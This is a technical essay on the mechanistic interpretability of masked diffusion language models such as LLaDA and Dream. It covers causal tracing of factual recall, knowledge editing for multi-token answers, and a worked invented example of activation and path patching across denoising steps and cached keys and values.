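Reuse could be tested more directly by running Dream with only the edges of Qwen's circuit intact and measuring how much of Dream's behaviour remains. Activations on the other edges should be replaced with activations from prompts that have the same masked positions, and the result compared with a random set of edges that has the same distribution over layers. If Qwen's edges did no better than the random set on Countdown but much better on indirect objects, that would be causal support for the claim that conversion preserves the indirect-object circuit and replaces the Countdown circuit.

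## Tracing a fact through one forward pass

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, can show where in a sentence a model looks up a fact. EAP-IG can't, because it ranks connections between components without recording token positions. Two studies applied causal tracing to LLaDA and Dream in 2026, and both found that the early MLPs at the subject of the sentence account for much of the model's recall of the fact, as in autoregressive models. The later study reports that in a masked diffusion model, the subject's position also takes in information from the words that state the relation, such as "is in the city of". If so, the two kinds of model look up facts in the same place but use different information to find them.

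### Where autoregressive models look up a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. It divides a fact into a subject ("The Space Needle"), a relation ("is in downtown") and an object ("Seattle"). The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The patched run restores the clean state at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle".

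Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

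In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the answer then reaches the last position. They blocked that position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, including the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. The subject's state contained many attributes by the time the last position read it. At "Iron Man", for example, they could decode "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The subject's position therefore gathers facts about the subject in general, and the last position uses the relation to select one.

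The causal mask forces this division of labour when the relation follows the subject. The state at "Needle" can't depend on the words to its right, so the model has to select the relevant fact later in the sentence. A masked diffusion model has no causal mask, so it could combine the subject and the relation at "Needle".

### Adding noise to the subject

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, using the instruction-tuned version of each. The paired models have similar parameter counts and the same number of layers. Park and Jo kept the noise from the original method, appended eight mask tokens to each prompt for the diffusion models, and scored the answer at the first mask. They used only facts with one-token answers that the model already predicted correctly.

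Noise lowers the probability of the answer more in some models than in others, so they divided each indirect effect by the size of the drop:

$$\text{IE} = 100 \times \frac{p_r - p_n}{p_c - p_n},$$

where $p_c$, $p_n$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the correct object in the clean, noisy and restored runs. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.45, the effect is 50%.

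All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. For the early site in LLaDA and Dream, two other methods gave similar results. One estimated each MLP's influence from gradients, and the other set the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers to zero. Their rank correlations with the tracing results across layers were between 0.90 and 0.98. The agreement with zeroing matters most, because restoration alone can't show that the prediction needs these MLPs.

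The pattern also held in three more pairs of models, except that in DiffuGPT-m (355 million parameters) the strongest effect was at the first subject token instead of the last.

The subject's state may depend on the number of appended masks. All three runs have the same eight masks, so the masks alone cannot cause differences between them, but the trace shows the state only for an input with eight masks. Park and Jo's editing experiments suggest the dependence is modest. They edited facts in the model using inputs with one mask per answer token, then tested the edits on generations of 8, 16 and 32 tokens. The success rate fell from 0.91 to between 0.82 and 0.86 in LLaDA, and from 0.97 to between 0.93 and 0.95 in Dream. These tests also changed the number of denoising steps, so the extra masks may account for only part of the drop.

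### Weaker peaks in the diffusion models

The early peak was lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. Causal tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts to which a model assigns high probability, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities in the clean run. The gap remained in every group. These examples give the peak effect in per cent.

| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
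|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

They conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions. The comparison rules out confidence as the explanation, but bidirectional attention could also lower the peaks by weakening the restoration. In LLaMA-3, the restored state at the last subject token can later attend only to itself and the tokens to its left. In LLaDA, it also attends to the relation words and the masks, which have absorbed noise from the subject in earlier layers and can pass it back. Restoring one state could therefore recover less of the answer in LLaDA even if the same amount of recall takes place at the subject in both models.

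Restoring the subject's state in LLaDA and then blocking its attention to everything on its right could separate these explanations. If the peak rose to LLaMA-3's level, returning noise would be the likely cause. A peak that stayed low would be harder to interpret, because blocking attention could also remove relation words that the lookup needs.

### Masking the subject instead

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) corrupted the input with masks. Their clean input masks only the object, and their corrupted input also masks the subject. LLaDA was trained on both kinds of input. Guo, Mao and Guo used the same normalised effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, but restored all the subject's tokens together, while Park and Jo restored one at a time.

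The clean and corrupted inputs differ only at the subject, so restoring the subject's embeddings would recreate the clean input exactly. This guarantees a large effect at the subject at the start of the network, whether the corruption is noise or masking. The experiment can still show which components carry the effect and how far into the network it stays at the subject.

| Restored at the subject in LLaDA | Indirect effect |
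|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 (the first layer) | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

The MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recover most of the answer even though the subject's embedding is still a mask, so their outputs must contain much of the information needed to produce the answer. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, so the retrieval is spread over several layers.

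Guo and colleagues say the high combined score is consistent with a two-stage process in which attention in layer 0 prepares the subject's state and the MLPs use it to look up the fact. The scores fit this account but don't establish it, because the two separate effects add up to 1.019, so the combined effect of 0.943 can be explained without any interaction between them. In another experiment, on 550 facts, restoring the MLPs of layers 0 to 8 without restoring attention recovered 0.917. If the samples are comparable, adding the first MLP to the other eight helps almost as much as adding the first attention layer.

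The severing test that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL would be more direct. They restored a state at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which showed that they acted through the MLPs. The equivalent test in LLaDA would restore attention in layer 0 while holding the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 at their corrupted values. If the effect of 0.238 disappeared, that would confirm that the attention output works through those MLPs.

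### Relation words in the subject's state

To find out what attention in layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues limited which words the subject's tokens could attend to and measured how much of the 0.238 effect remained. When the tokens could attend only to the relation words, the effect was 0.199, or 84% of the total. The effect was 0.049 when they could attend only to other parts of the subject, 0.008 when each could attend only to itself, and −0.008 when they could attend only to masks. The standard errors for the two largest values were 0.044 and 0.035, so it is more certain that the relation words had the largest effect than that their share was exactly 84%.

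This experiment measures something slightly narrower than whether relation words reach the subject. The relation words are visible in both runs, so in the first layer their value vectors $v_t$ are the same in both. For one head, the difference between the clean and corrupted messages from relation words $R$ to subject position $i$ is

$$W_O \sum_{t\in R}\left(A^{\text{clean}}_{it} - A^{\text{corrupted}}_{it}\right) v_t.$$

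Only the attention weights $A$ differ between the clean and masked runs. When a mask replaces the subject, its position can still attend to "is in the city of", but in the clean run the real subject distributes its attention over those words in a particular way.

An experiment on Dream shows more directly that the relation reaches the subject's state. The researchers gave Dream requests such as 'For "A", identify the director', where A is a film, and took the hidden state at the film's title after layer 0. They compared it with the states at the title in four short factual statements per film, each giving a different relation. Among the statements about the same film, the one with the most similar state had the right relation 54.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Subtracting the relation words' layer 0 messages from the title's state lowered this to 27.1%, while subtracting random messages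 of matched size had little effect. The film could still be identified correctly from the state every time, so the intervention removed the relation but not the film's identity.

Inserting messages from a request about a different relation made the state match that relation 56.4% of the time, up from 14.9%. Removing the original messages also reduced relation information in the input to the output matrix of the next layer's MLP, where accuracy fell from 41.8% to 30.2%. So the relation words affect the input to an early MLP in Dream. But these scores measure similarity between states, and the experiment doesn't test whether changing the messages changes the fact that Dream recalls.

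The state after layer 0 encodes which relation words are nearby more reliably than which relation belongs to which subject. When a request named two films and then asked for the director of "the former" and the producer of "the latter", the state matched the wrong relation 48.0% of the time and the right one 42.5%. Resolving "former" and "latter" evidently takes more than one layer.

### A late peak that depends on the early one

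Guo and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time in LLaDA and found one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. The second peak might mean that the model retrieves the fact again, or that information retrieved earlier passes through those layers.

To distinguish these possibilities, they restored the early states at the subject while holding the late ones at their corrupted values. This is a form of path-specific patching, because it measures the effect of the early states without the route through the late states. Each late state includes everything the residual stream has carried up to that layer, so fixing the late states blocks any information still at the subject. The effect fell from 0.946 to 0.019, which shows that almost none of the signal needed for the answer had left the subject before layer 18.

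The reverse experiment restored the late states while blocking the early ones, and the effect stayed at 1.012. The block could not have changed the result, because the early states already have their corrupted values in a corrupted run, and restoring a later layer cannot change them. The comparison is a useful check on the code, but only the first experiment gives evidence that the two sites work in series.

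It is less certain whether the late layers merely pass the fact along. When the researchers restored only MLP outputs, the early MLPs recovered 0.917 and the late ones 0.207, which suggests that most of the retrieval happens early. Blocking the late site reduced the early MLPs' effect from 0.917 to 0.148. If this block applied only to MLP outputs, the residual stream could still carry the early signal forward, and the large drop would mean that the late MLPs do something necessary for the answer.

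The effect of restoring a state moves from the subject to the mask near the end of the network. From layer 1 to about layer 24, restoring the whole state at the subject recovered between 0.7 and 0.9 of the answer, while restoring the state at the mask recovered almost nothing. The two curves crossed between layers 25 and 28, and in the last few layers restoring the state at the mask recovered nearly the whole answer. A patching experiment that covered only the mask would therefore fail to detect the fact in most of LLaDA's 32 layers.

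### Dream, and facts queried in reverse

Tracing 432 facts in Dream gave similar results. The subject's state had its largest effect around layer 5 and remained important until about layer 20, with MLPs again contributing in the early layers. Attention at the subject had an effect of about 0.25 in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that.

Dream's early attention peak is weaker evidence that the subject absorbs relation words, because autoregressive Qwen models have one too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention at the last subject token had a larger effect than MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Park and Jo also found early attention effects in both Qwen2.5-7B and Dream. The causal mask prevents Qwen's subject tokens from attending to relation words that come after them, so Qwen's peak must have another cause. *Mass-Editing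 Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar peak in GPT-J and suggested that attention was assembling the parts of the subject's name. Dream may have inherited a similar process from Qwen. The experiment that subtracts relation messages is better evidence that Dream's subject absorbs relation words, because it targets those words specifically.

Dream also had an attention peak at the relation words in layers 18 to 23, with an effect of about 0.20. Its shifted predictions may explain this, since the position to the left of the blank usually holds the last word of the relation in these prompts. But Guo and colleagues report that the effect moves to the mask in Dream's top layers. The shift rules this out in the final layer for one-token answers, so the result must come from longer answers or from how they labelled positions.

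Another LLaDA experiment left the object visible and masked the subject in the middle of the sentence. The object then showed the pattern previously seen at the subject. Its state recovered more than 0.9 of the answer in the early layers, attention in layer 0 had an effect of about 0.45, and the masked subject became important near the end. The early effect at the object follows partly from the design, since only the object differs between the two runs. The MLP effect and the late transfer to the masked subject don't follow from the design, and they suggest that LLaDA uses a similar process in both directions.

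### How noise and masks could give different answers

Both studies found that early MLPs at the subject are important and that the answer position becomes dominant late in the network. Guo and colleagues found an attention effect of 0.238 in layer 0 of LLaDA, whereas Park and Jo reported early attention contributions only for Qwen and Dream.

The type of corruption could explain this. Noise affects the first layers most directly, because they read the damaged embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that noise made a first-layer attention head in GPT-2 small appear to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that the head helps. The noise largely removed the head's normal attention pattern. A first-layer process that gathers relation words in LLaDA could fail in the same way.

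When masks are used to corrupt the subject, restoring its states may also restore signals about the mask fraction. In the small models that Catruna and Radoi studied, those signals appear after the first attention layer, which is also where the disputed effect appears. In the attention experiment, letting the subject attend only to masks restored nothing, which is evidence against this explanation, but the MLP scores have no such control.

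Masking the subject and adding noise to it may also lead the model to different wrong answers. With "□ □ is in the city of □", LLaDA can predict cities that are common in general. Noise may leave traces of the original name, or make it resemble another name so that the model recalls the wrong fact. The correct city's probability could drop by the same amount in both cases, even though restoration would have to correct different errors.

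The studies also restored different numbers of tokens and layers, so it is impossible to tell from their published scores how much of the disagreement comes from corruption. A direct comparison would use the same facts in LLaDA and restore the same states under three types of corruption: noise, masks, and a different subject with the same number of tokens. Swapping the subject would leave the blanks unchanged, as in Kong and colleagues' use of EAP-IG. If the swap also gave a first-layer attention effect near 0.24, noise would probably be hiding the effect. If the effect appeared only with masks, the extra blanks would be a more likely source.

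### Does the fact sit at the subject?

In an autoregressive model, the claim that a fact is located at the subject means that the subject's state makes many attributes available before the relation selects one. Guo and colleagues' results suggest a narrower meaning for masked diffusion models, in which the lookup still happens at the subject but the subject's state already depends on the relation. The contrast is weaker when the relation comes first, as in "The capital of France is", because the subject's state in an autoregressive model can then also depend on the relation.

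Neither study corrupted the relation to test its role in recall. The relation words were intact in the corrupted run, so there was little to restore at those positions. Their low scores in LLaDA's early layers therefore don't show that they are unimportant.

Patching between two relations would be a better test. A researcher could take the subject's early state from "The Eiffel Tower was designed by □" and insert it into "The Eiffel Tower is located in □". In an autoregressive model, this patch has no effect because the two states are identical. If it moved LLaDA's answer from "Paris" towards "Gustave", that would show that the subject's state encodes the relation. Both inputs are ordinary text with the same number of blanks, so neither noise nor the mask fraction could explain the change.

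Guo and colleagues' editing experiments roughly measure how much the wording matters. They changed the weights of an early MLP in LLaDA so that its usual input for a fact would produce a new answer. They then measured how strongly other questions activated the change, with 1 meaning as strongly as the input used for the edit. Paraphrases scored 0.61, reverse questions that asked for the subject scored 0.08, and questions about other subjects scored 0.03. Rewording the relation therefore changes the MLP's input but leaves much of it the same.

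The researchers argue that edits fail on paraphrases because rewording the relation changes the state at the subject. Fitting the edit to versions of the sentence with some relation words masked made it work better on paraphrases. But when they used the full set of varied inputs, the activation score rose only from 0.61 to 0.62, while the change in the output more than doubled. Most of the improvement evidently came from a better output, since the edit activated on paraphrases only slightly more than before. The editing results are therefore weaker evidence that the lookup depends strongly on wording than the paraphrase scores alone would suggest.

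### When the answer has several tokens

Successful editing is weak evidence about where a model normally retrieves a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found differences between the layers that causal tracing identifies and those where edits work best. Park and Jo saw a similar mismatch in Dream, where the two rankings of layers had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.98 in LLaDA. An edit that works at one stage of generation and fails at the next is more informative, because the edited weights are the same at both stages.

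Park and Jo edited the early MLPs at the last subject token. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they put two masks in the answer and searched for an MLP output that made the model predict both words. They then changed the weights to produce that output. One-token edits worked almost as well as in autoregressive models, but edits with longer answers often failed. The table gives the share of edits that produced the complete new answer, from 200 facts at each answer length. The corrected versions also used partly filled answers when fitting the edit.

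| Tokens in answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The original edit was fitted only to inputs in which every answer token was masked. During generation, the model fills in one token and then runs again on the partly complete answer. To see whether this change caused the failures, Park and Jo selected cases where LLaDA predicted the whole new answer correctly from the fully masked input, then revealed the answer's first token. For two-token answers, the remaining prediction became wrong in 33.1% of cases. For four-token answers, at least one of the remaining three became wrong in 53.4%. The revealed token was always correct, so an earlier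 mistake by the model can't explain these failures.

When the edited models generated complete answers, their wrong answers were often partly correct. For example, when the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", one edited model produced "dance". Between 60 and 74% of the wrong answers had at least one correct token in the right position.

In their correction, Park and Jo revealed a random selection of answer tokens at each fitting step after the first. They also used more fitting steps, four times as many for LLaDA and twice as many for Dream. In a control on LLaDA that kept the answers fully masked, the extra steps alone raised the success rate for four-token answers from 0.27 to 0.39. Adding partly filled answers raised it to 0.73, so most of the gain came from them. Park and Jo report no equivalent control for Dream, where they also allowed larger edits. Guo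 and colleagues added partly filled answers to their own editor's training, and its score on freely generated LLaDA answers rose from 0.250 to 0.430.

Park and Jo's repair also suggests that the subject's early state stays fairly stable as the answer is filled in, while later layers respond to it differently. An edit has to activate on the right input at the subject and produce an output that later layers can use. Park and Jo changed only how they chose the output and still took the input from the fully masked prompt. If the subject's early state changed greatly once part of the answer was visible, the edit would rarely activate, and a better output could do little to help. Measuring how strongly the edit activates after each token is filled would test this. Both studies traced facts with the whole answer masked, so for longer answers their maps cover only the first denoising step.

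## A worked example of patching across two denoising steps

A patch at one denoising step of a standard masked diffusion model can affect later steps only by changing which blanks the sampler fills or which tokens it puts there. Before measuring how an early patch affects later text, a researcher therefore has to decide which of these may change. In the small invented example below, that decision changes the measured effect from 0.25 to 0.65.

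### The computation unrolled over steps

Within one forward pass, a node is a component at a particular layer and position, such as the MLP output in layer 10 at the word "lost". Over several passes, a node also needs a step number, because the same MLP runs again on a changed text. The unrolled graph contains one copy of the single-pass graph for each step, and the sampler joins the copies:

```
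text 1 ──> layers ──> predictions ──> sampler: which blanks? which tokens?
   │                                                  │
   └──── tokens and blanks left as they were ────┐    │

v    v

text 2 ──> layers ──> predictions
```

Write $x_k$ for the text at step $k$, $S_k$ for the set of positions the sampler fills, and $v_{k,i}$ for the token it puts at position $i$. The next text is

$$x_{k+1,i} = \begin{cases} v_{k,i} & \text{if } i \in S_k, \\ x_{k,i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

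No activation appears on the right-hand side. Activations affect the next step only through $S_k$ and $v_{k,i}$, which depend on the predictions. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2025) also describes generation this way, as a decision process whose entire state is the prompt and the partly masked answer.

### With the text frozen, an early patch does nothing later

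Suppose a researcher patches step 1 but forces the sampler to fill the same blanks with the same tokens as in the unpatched run. Then $x_2$ is identical in both runs. The weights are identical too, so every activation at step 2 has the same value, and the same holds for every later step. The patch therefore has no effect after step 1, apart from hardware rounding. The progress signal also returns to its unpatched value, because the model recomputes it from the text at each step.

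This holds for any weights, so the result is not evidence that the patched activation was unimportant. It is a good test of patching code, though. If a patch at step 1 changes a prediction at step 2 while the text is frozen, either the code left the patch on or the model has another connection between steps.

Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, call the loss of information between steps the sampling wall. In their example, one position has probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for two tokens, and another has 0.20 and 0.80. If the sampler picks the second token in both cases, the next step cannot distinguish them. Sampling also discards whatever the model computed at blanks it did not fill. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that hidden states at such blanks may serve as intermediate reasoning for other positions, but they can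 do so only within a pass, since each blank starts the next pass as a plain mask embedding.

Jo and colleagues built models that carry over information normally discarded between steps, by adding each position's final hidden vector to its embedding at the next step. Accuracy on a version of Countdown rose from 45% to 56.3%, so this information can be useful to a model trained to use it. In these models, a patch at step 1 can affect step 2 even when the text is frozen.

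### Two blanks and one patch

All the numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "Ann lost the toy and Bob found it. □ gave the toy to □." The corrupted prompt swaps the names, so Bob lost the toy and Ann found it. The two blanks are positions 1 and 2. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and, at step 1 only, restores the clean residual stream at "lost" in one middle layer.

The sampler fills one blank per step. It picks the blank whose most likely token has the highest probability and writes that token there. The score is the probability of "Ann" at position 2 in the pass where the sampler fills that position.

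In the unpatched run, step 1 gives "Ann" a probability of 0.60 at position 1. At position 2, it gives "Bob" 0.70 and "Ann" 0.30. The sampler fills position 2 first, so the score is 0.30.

In the patched run, step 1 gives "Bob" a probability of 0.80 at position 1 and "Ann" 0.55 at position 2. The sampler now fills position 1 first, with "Bob". Step 2 runs unpatched on "Bob gave the toy to □" and gives "Ann" 0.75, which is plausible because people rarely give things to themselves.

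To compare the two orders, the researcher needs one more unpatched run, in which the sampler has to fill position 1 first. It writes "Ann" there, and at step 2 the model gives "Ann" a probability of only 0.10 at position 2.

| Order | Unpatched score | Patched score | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely by confidence | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Position 2 always first | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
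| Position 1 always first | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The free-running effect, 0.45, measures how the patch changes this model's output with this sampler. It compares a probability from step 1 with one from step 2, when one fewer position is blank. When position 2 is always filled first, the score comes from the patched step itself, so 0.25 measures an effect within one forward pass.

When position 1 always comes first, the patch can affect the score only through the word placed there. The effect of 0.65 is therefore the difference in score between continuing from "Bob" and continuing from "Ann". If the researcher also froze that word, both runs would score 0.10 with "Ann" or 0.75 with "Bob", which matches the zero-effect result.

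### Splitting the effect into order and token choice

The patch changed both the order and the predictions, and the free-running effect combines the two. To separate them, change the order first and keep the unpatched predictions. The score moves from 0.30 to 0.10, so the order contributes −0.20. Then let the patch change the token at position 1 from "Ann" to "Bob". The score moves from 0.10 to 0.75, so the token choice contributes +0.65:

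$$0.45 = (0.10 - 0.30) + (0.75 - 0.10) = -0.20 + 0.65.$$

The first part is the effect the patch would have if it could change the order but not the words. The second is the effect the patched word adds once position 1 comes first. The new order alone makes "Ann" less likely at position 2, because the unpatched model has already placed "Ann" at position 1.

The split depends on which change comes first. Patching the predictions while position 2 is still filled first raises the score by 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.55. Changing the order afterwards raises it to 0.75, so the order contributes +0.20. The two changes reinforce each other, since filling position 1 first helps only if the model puts "Bob" there. Averaging this +0.20 with the −0.20 from changing the order first would give zero, which would wrongly suggest that the order made no difference. Reporting all four scores (0.30, 0.10, 0.55 and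 0.75) is safer than reporting a single figure for the order.

The order has large effects in real models too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Denoising Trajectories in dLLMs*, compared several rules for choosing which blanks to fill on GSM8K. Individual rules solved between 46.2 and 66.6% of the problems, but only 11.5% of the problems were solved by none of the rules. Part of this gap may be luck, since any varied set of attempts would solve more problems than a single attempt. They also found that filling one blank tends to raise the model's confidence at neighbouring blanks. In one run, end-of-sequence tokens filled in early at the far end of the answer led to many more there, while the beginning stayed mostly blank. A patch that changes one early choice could change many later ones in the same way.

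The timing of a token can matter even when the token is right. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, looked at predictions in LLaDA that already matched the finished text while their positions were still masked. For 28.7% of these, filling the position early would have led to a partly masked text that the original run never passed through. This figure does not measure how often the final answer would change.

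### Which orders a patch can change

A patch can affect the order only if the rule for choosing the order depends on the model's activations, as confidence-based rules do. Jazbec and colleagues trained a small network that uses the model's confidences to choose which blanks to fill, so any change to those confidences can change the order.

Some unmasking rules use hidden states directly. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) tested a rule that takes LLaDA's last-layer states as input, and Sakurai and colleagues combined such states with confidence. With these rules, a patch could leave every confidence unchanged and still change the unmasking order, so the unrolled graph needs an extra edge from the last layer to the sampler.

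Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, describe an order that no patch can change. They give each position $\ell$ its own masking schedule, which makes some orders more likely than others, and prove that the training loss is then an average over orders:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(i)} \mid x_{\pi(<i)}\big)\Big].$$

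$\pi$ is an ordering of the positions, and $x_{\pi(<i)}$ is the text with only the positions earlier in that order visible. The schedules determine how likely each order is. The order does not depend on the words generated so far, so a researcher can draw it before the first pass and use it in both runs. The patch can then affect the result only through token choices and the score itself. Garg and colleagues tested learned schedules only on tabular data, using models with about 86,000 parameters.

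The same formula helps justify forcing an unmasking order on an ordinary masked diffusion model. With one schedule for all positions, every order is equally likely in training, so a forced order doesn't give the model an unfamiliar pattern of blanks. But it may make the model fill a blank before it can predict that token well, and a poor token will influence the rest of the text.

The obvious choice is to force the order from the unpatched run. When a researcher starts from a finished text and has no recorded run, a method called TRACE can propose an order. Tai, Ding and colleagues (2026) developed it in *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models* to produce realistic partly masked texts. TRACE assigns each answer token to a permitted step, measures the token's log-probability at every step it could occupy, and reassigns the tokens to raise the total log-probability. It repeats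 this until the assignment stops changing or it reaches a set limit. The resulting order is likely under the model but may differ from the one a confidence rule would have chosen.

### Path patching over steps

The sampler adds two kinds of connection that path patching can isolate. Predictions at step $k$ affect the choice of positions $S_k$ and the choice of tokens $v_{k,i}$. They also determine the score if the sampler fills the scored position at that step. A researcher can send the patched predictions to some of these and the unpatched predictions to the rest:

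1. Run step $k$ without the patch and then with it, and save both sets of predictions.
2. For the order, the tokens and the score, decide separately which set to use.
3. Build the next text from those choices, and run the remaining steps without the patch.
4. Compare the score with the one from the unpatched run.

Using the patched predictions only for the order gives 0.10, an effect of −0.20. Using them only for the tokens and the score gives 0.55, an effect of +0.25. These effects add up to 0.05, less than the total effect of 0.45, because each change has a more positive effect when the other is present.

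*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* grades such hypotheses by the proportion explained, which is one minus the ratio of the error left by the proposed paths to the full effect. Keeping only the route through tokens and the score gives 0.55 instead of 0.75, an error of 0.20, so the proportion explained is 1 − 0.20/0.45, or 56%. Keeping only the order gives −44%, which is worse than assuming that no path matters. The original method averages over many inputs, as a real study would have to do.

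A path can include components inside each pass. For instance, it might run from "lost" to a head at position 1 in step 1, through the token "Bob", and then to a head at position 2 in step 2. Only text passes between steps, so a researcher can test the two halves separately. The first experiment tests whether the path changes the token at position 1. The second changes "Ann" to "Bob" in step 2, only in the input to the chosen head, and measures the score.

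The first half has a threshold that ordinary path patching lacks. Assume that the two names share all the probability at position 1. The logit of "Ann" is then 0.41 above that of "Bob" without the patch and 1.39 below it with the patch, a shift of 1.79. Suppose six heads each contribute 0.30 of that shift, and position 1 always comes first. Patching any one head leaves "Ann" in the lead, and omitting any one head from the full patch leaves "Bob" in the lead. Testing heads one at a time would therefore show zero effect on the final score in either direction, although the six together have an effect of 0.65.

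Automated searches would have the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC, which works backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time and deletes edges whose effect is below a threshold. Here it would delete four of the six heads without changing the score and keep the last two, because deleting a fifth would bring "Ann" back. The order of testing alone would determine which two it keeps. Measuring the logit difference at position 1 in step 1 avoids the problem, because each head's effect of 0.30 is then visible.

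Results are also hard to combine across prompts. *InversionView* (2024) notes that path patching is problematic when the relevant positions vary between inputs. A single circuit for all inputs obscures what each position does, while a separate circuit for each input is slow to find and needs further interpretation. In a diffusion model, the relevant step varies as well. If the sampler fills the answer at step 1 for one prompt and at step 9 for another, the same head at step 1 has a different role in each. Counting steps backwards from the one that fills the answer would align the prompts better, though the tokens filled earlier may still differ.

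The amount of computation is another obstacle. A patch at step $k$ of $K$ requires rerunning every step from $k$ to the end, so testing one edge at each step in turn takes $K(K+1)/2$ forward passes. For the twelve steps of Dream's Countdown answers, that is 78 passes per edge. With about 936,000 edges in each pass, a complete search would take about 73 million passes.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied path patching across denoising steps. Catruna and Radoi called mechanistic work on masked diffusion models "still emerging" in July, and the studies they list analyse features, attention and the effects of conversion. The closest study is *TimeROME-DLM* by Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), which restores a state at one layer and step, lets the sampler continue freely and measures a temporal indirect effect on later predictions. Because this patch is free-running,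 it does not separate the effect of the unmasking order from the effect of the tokens.

### Cached keys and values connect the steps directly

Many fast samplers store keys and values at one step and reuse them at later ones, so a patch can affect a later step without changing any text. Tai and colleagues describe two versions of this in Fast-dLLM, a method that fills in the answer block by block. At the start of each block, a full forward pass stores the keys and values of the whole sequence. In the block's remaining steps, both versions recompute the keys and values of the block itself. The prefix version reuses the stored ones for the text before the block, and the dual version also reuses those for the text after it.

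Suppose the two blanks in the example form one block, and the sampler caches the prompt's keys and values at step 1. The patch at "lost" changes that word's keys and values in the next layer and, through attention, those of the other prompt words in the layers above. Step 2 then reuses the changed keys and values. If position 1 is always filled first and "Ann" is frozen there, step 2 without caching gives 0.10 with or without the patch. If caching raised this to 0.25 in the patched run, the extra 0.15 would have come through the cache. To measure this route alone, a researcher can run step 2 twice on the same text, once with the cache from the patched run and once with the cache from the unpatched run.

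A patch inside the current block is harder to follow. The next step recomputes the patched position, but the patch has already changed other positions through attention, and the cache may have stored those changes. Timing also affects whether the patch persists, because only a patch made at the block's first step enters the cache.

Caching changes the unpatched model too. Tai and colleagues define the cache-reuse error as the difference between the stored states and the ones a full forward pass would give:

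$$E = C^{\text{reuse}} - C^{\text{full}}.$$

This is generally nonzero in a diffusion model. According to *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), most caches added to existing diffusion models only approximate the full computation. A circuit found without caching may therefore work somewhat differently in a deployed model with caching. A block diffusion model reuses the states of finished blocks by design, so a patch can affect all later blocks if it is active in the pass that writes those states.

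In an autoregressive model, $E$ is zero, but a patch still affects later tokens because they attend directly to the patched position through the cache. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used this to study how language models prepare rhymes. It replaced one hidden state near the start of a line with a state from a different couplet, then let the model continue. A successful patch steered the line towards the other couplet's rhyme. The information could reach the rhyming word even if every word in between stayed the same. In a masked diffusion model without caching, a plan for a later word must either be visible in the text or be recomputed at each step.

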